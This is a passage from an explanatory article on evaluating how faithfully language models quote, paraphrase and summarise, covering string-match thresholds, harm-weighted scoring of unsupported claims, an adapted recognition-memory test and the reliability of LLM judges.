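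A yes-or-no label for each statement would give an error rate of 75%. With separate scores, one of the two quotations has a wording error and two of the four statements have a meaning error. The wording error rate should cover only text presented as exact, because otherwise a model could lower it by adding paraphrases. If the user asked for exact text, a clearly labelled paraphrase fails the wording check, but the model has not presented it as exact.

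The string match needs a rule about small differences. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) asked models to complete couplets by the Persian poets Hafez and Saadi. They counted a verse as exact if it was within one, two or three character edits of the original, depending on its length, and as a partial match if its character error rate was at most 20%. These thresholds are reasonable for poems with minor spelling variants, but they would be dangerous for the trial plan. The plan's 70-character sentence would be allowed two edits, so a version with "24 March" would count as exact, and the version with "will" would count as a partial match. For most documents, it is safer to ignore differences in layout but allow none in letters or digits.

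A string match also can't replace the meaning check. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a coding assistant to "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are notes in a program about what kind of data it handles). The assistant's summary of the conversation kept the preference for type hints but left out "everywhere". An exact-match test would fail that summary, but it would also fail "add type hints to all code", which keeps the full meaning.

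### Weighting unsupported claims by harm

VetScore, the method that Kartáč and colleagues developed for veterinary answers, splits each passage of an answer into claims. A language model decides whether the cited excerpts support each claim, which gives *v* = 1 if they do and *v* = 0 if they don't. It also rates the claim's potential harm *w* from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating ignores whether the claim is correct and asks how much harm could follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is:

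*S* = 1 − [Σ *w*ⱼᵖ(1 − *v*ⱼ)] / [Σ *w*ⱼᵖ], with *p* = 2.426

The fraction is the share of the total harm weight that belongs to unsupported claims. Suppose an answer about a drug for dogs makes three claims, and only the dose lacks support:

| Claim | Harm | Weight | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 2 mg per kilogram | 5 | 49.6 | no |
| Older dogs may take longer to recover | 2 | 5.4 | yes |
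| The study came out in 2019 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |

The supported claims have 6.4 of the 56.0 points of weight, so the score is about 0.11. Without weights it would be two out of three, or 0.67. If the year were the only unsupported claim, the weighted score would be 0.98 and the unweighted one would still be 0.67.

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that claims with a harm rating of 5 get half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. The weights for ratings 1 to 4 are about 1, 5.4, 14.4 and 28.9, and their sum is close to the 49.6 for a rating of 5. The exponent is a convention, since nobody has shown that a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a wrong year. With an exponent of 1, the example would score 0.38. When Kartáč and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 3, the judges' correlations with experts hardly changed, so the exponent matters more for a single answer's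 score than for choosing a judge.

Because the score is a share, a long answer can score well despite a dangerous error. Adding nine well-supported claims with a harm rating of 5 to the example would raise its score from 0.11 to 0.90, even though the dose would still be unsupported. Kartáč and colleagues therefore also calculate an absolute version, which sums the weights of the unsupported claims without dividing by the total. In the example, this version is 49.6 with or without the nine added claims.

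Harm is difficult to rate. Three of the study's veterinary annotators, including at least one practitioner, judged each claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.623 on whether the excerpts supported a claim but only 0.467 on its potential harm. A statistical analysis suggested that much of the disagreement on harm arose because some raters were consistently stricter than others. One person's rating is therefore a weak basis for a harm score, but averaging several raters or adjusting for their strictness should help.

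The harm ratings also didn't improve every version of the score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted share for each passage correlated at 0.78 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.79 for a version without harm ratings. In the absolute version, the ratings raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. They also made the method more precise at flagging high-risk passages. An evaluator could reasonably report the plain share of supported claims and list the unsupported claims that could do serious harm.

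A misquotation needs a different question about harm from a meaning error, because a vet who reads a faithful paraphrase in quotation marks will probably still treat the animal correctly. The evaluator should ask what could go wrong if someone relied on the exact words, as a lawyer might with "shall" and "must".

### An adapted recognition test

These scores don't show why a model put a paraphrase in quotation marks. The model might be unable to tell exact text from reworded text, or it might have that ability but not have checked. Conjoint recognition, the memory test that fuzzy-trace theorists use, could help separate these explanations.

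The evaluator would give the model a passage and then a series of test sentences, with one of three instructions: accept only sentences that appear word for word in the passage, accept only rewordings, or accept both. Unrelated sentences would serve as controls. The table gives the correct answers for the trial plan. Its last row adds to the psychologists' design a test of whether the model detects a small change of meaning.

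| Test sentence | "Only exact" | "Only rewordings" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial may be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol. | yes | no | yes |
| If enrolment stays below 200, the study could run until 14 March. | no | yes | yes |
| Nurses will record each patient's weight every Monday. | no | no | no |
| The trial will be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol. | no | no | no |

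A model that relied only on similar meaning would accept the copy and the paraphrase equally often under every instruction. Stahl and Klauer's simplified version would need fewer questions, but Liu and Brainerd question how well it measures recollection rejection, so using three separate instructions is safer.

Suppose two models each judge 100 paraphrases under "only exact" and 100 sentences with a changed meaning under "only rewordings". The first wrongly accepts 30 paraphrases and no changed sentences, and the second wrongly accepts 30 changed sentences and no paraphrases. Both have an error rate of 15%, but the first would be bad at checking quotations and the second would be bad at checking paraphrases.

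No published study appears to have given a language model all three instructions. In the closest experiments, models only judge whether an item was studied. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models 120 words from lists of related words. GPT-4.1 correctly accepted every studied word, but also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of other new words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with human false memory, though people often accept more than half of such lures. Two small open models rejected all the critical lures.

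The unrelated items are essential because a model may accept lures simply by answering yes too often. In a similar test by de Langis and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B accepted about 20% of the lures and no unrelated words, which suggests that the related meaning caused its errors. Qwen2 7B accepted about 32% of the lures but also 33% of the unrelated words, so it probably just answered yes too often. The larger models in each family made almost no mistakes.

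Modern models may find single words too easy, but sentences with swapped details should be harder. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 hundreds of made-up facts about which object was in which place, then tested it on true pairs and recombined ones. It accepted at least 97% of the true pairs in every condition. It wrongly accepted 17% of the recombined pairs when each object and place appeared in only one fact, and 53% when each appeared in 20. A test based on a table of drug doses should therefore include doses from the table paired with the wrong drugs.

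False acceptances in that experiment also rose from 13% early in the test to 65% near the end, perhaps because all 1,960 questions were in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each test sentence would avoid this. The evaluator should also vary the prompt. When de Langis and colleagues did so with two small models, 16% of the time a lead of at least ten percentage points for one model became a lead of at least ten points for the other.

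*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that exact and gist-like memory can be separate inside a model. It studies two small models that each have an attention cache, which lets the model look up individual earlier words, and a recurrent state, which compresses everything the model has read into a fixed amount of space. The researchers gave the models a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", deleted either the cache or the state, and asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. With only the cache, the models correctly answered no, while with only the state they often answered yes, though they rarely accepted unrelated words.

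Deleting a record puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of the errors. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this by combining intact records from two texts, but they tested fact retrieval and following language instructions, not false recognition. Many language models also have no recurrent state, so the result may not apply to them.

### Recognizing exact words is not reproducing them

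Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave models the first verse of a couplet and asked them either to write the second verse or to choose it from three options. Without web access, the models had to rely on their training. A model could choose the right verse and still misquote it when asked to write it.

| Model and poet | Chose the right verse | Wrote the verse, exactly or nearly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Hafez | 92.9% | 44.5% |
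| GPT-5.2, Saadi | 85.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hafez | 66.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Hafez | 51.6% | 0.2% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so Gemma's 51.6% is less impressive than it looks. Knowing a verse's meaning was also not enough to reproduce its wording. When GPT-5.2 was also given a prose explanation of each Hafez couplet, it chose the right verse every time but wrote it only 51.6% of the time.

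The wrong options were other real verses by the same poet, so a model could sometimes choose correctly by matching the theme of the first verse. *Hubble* (2025) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of paraphrases of which only one was in the model's training data. It tests whether the model gives that one a higher probability. A separate test gives the model the start of a training passage and compares its continuation with the original.

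The gap should be much smaller when the source is in the model's context, since even older models could copy long strings of digits. But vision-language models silently correct text even when the page is in their input, so evaluators can't assume that the gap disappears. They should also ask the model to reproduce particular sentences and check the output by string match.

### Unclear claims, unreliable judges and too many scores

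Separate scoring requires evaluators to judge claimed fidelity, which is often unclear. For example, some readers would take "The plan says the trial may be extended" as a quotation despite the missing quotation marks. Evaluators can reasonably assume that an answer without quotation marks doesn't claim exact words, unless the task requires them. They can put the remaining unclear cases in a separate class and calculate the wording error rate with and without them. Suppose 5 of 100 clear quotations are wrong, and 12 of 20 unclear ones would be wrong if they were quotations. The error rate is then 5% without the unclear cases and 14% with them. A gap that large suggests the developer should make the model mark its quotations more clearly. Nobody seems to have measured how well annotators agree on claimed fidelity, so any evaluation that uses it should report their agreement.

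LLM judges are unreliable on small changes of meaning and often miss a dropped condition. This is a serious problem for the meaning score but does not affect the string match, which is one reason to keep the two scores separate. Judges also agree more closely with experts when asked narrow questions. When Kartáč and colleagues asked four models for a single overall score, the correlation with experts was between 0.29 and 0.49. It was between 0.68 and 0.80 when the same models judged support and harm separately for each claim. Splitting answers into claims can change their meaning, as happened slightly in 5 of the 120 passages they checked.

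Evaluators can also measure how often a judge is wrong by planting errors. If it catches a share *d* of the planted errors and wrongly flags a share *a* of good outputs, and it flags a share *f* of the real outputs, then the true error rate is approximately:

(*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

If a judge catches 60% of planted errors, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and flags 16% of real outputs, the estimated true error rate is (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 20%. The true rate will be higher than this if the planted errors are easier to notice than real errors.

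A single score often hides the comparison that matters. In part of their competition, Alansari and colleagues averaged a score for detecting hallucinations with a score for also choosing the correct answer, so someone who only needs a detector can't tell from the average which system to choose. Several scores are harder to compare than one, however, and a developer can advertise whichever looks best. Evaluators who need a ranking can choose the main score for the task before testing and set a minimum for the others.

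The table lists suggested requirements for five common kinds of output. Quotations and figures inside a summary or paraphrase also have to meet their own requirements.

| Output | Wording | Meaning | What the output should mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every character matches, including misspellings | A separate count of errors in names, numbers and negations | Unreadable text, guesses and corrections |
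| Quotation | Every quoted word appears at the cited place | The quotation keeps its conditions and supports the claim beside it | Omissions and insertions |
| Figure | Digits and units match, unless the output converts or rounds them | The number belongs to the right item, group and period | Conversions, rounding and calculations |
| Paraphrase | No match needed, and no quotation marks | Negations, conditions, scope and certainty match the original source, not an earlier paraphrase | That it is a paraphrase, if the user asked for exact words |
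| Summary | No match needed | The source supports every claim, and no omission misleads | Background from outside the source, with a separate count of true additions |
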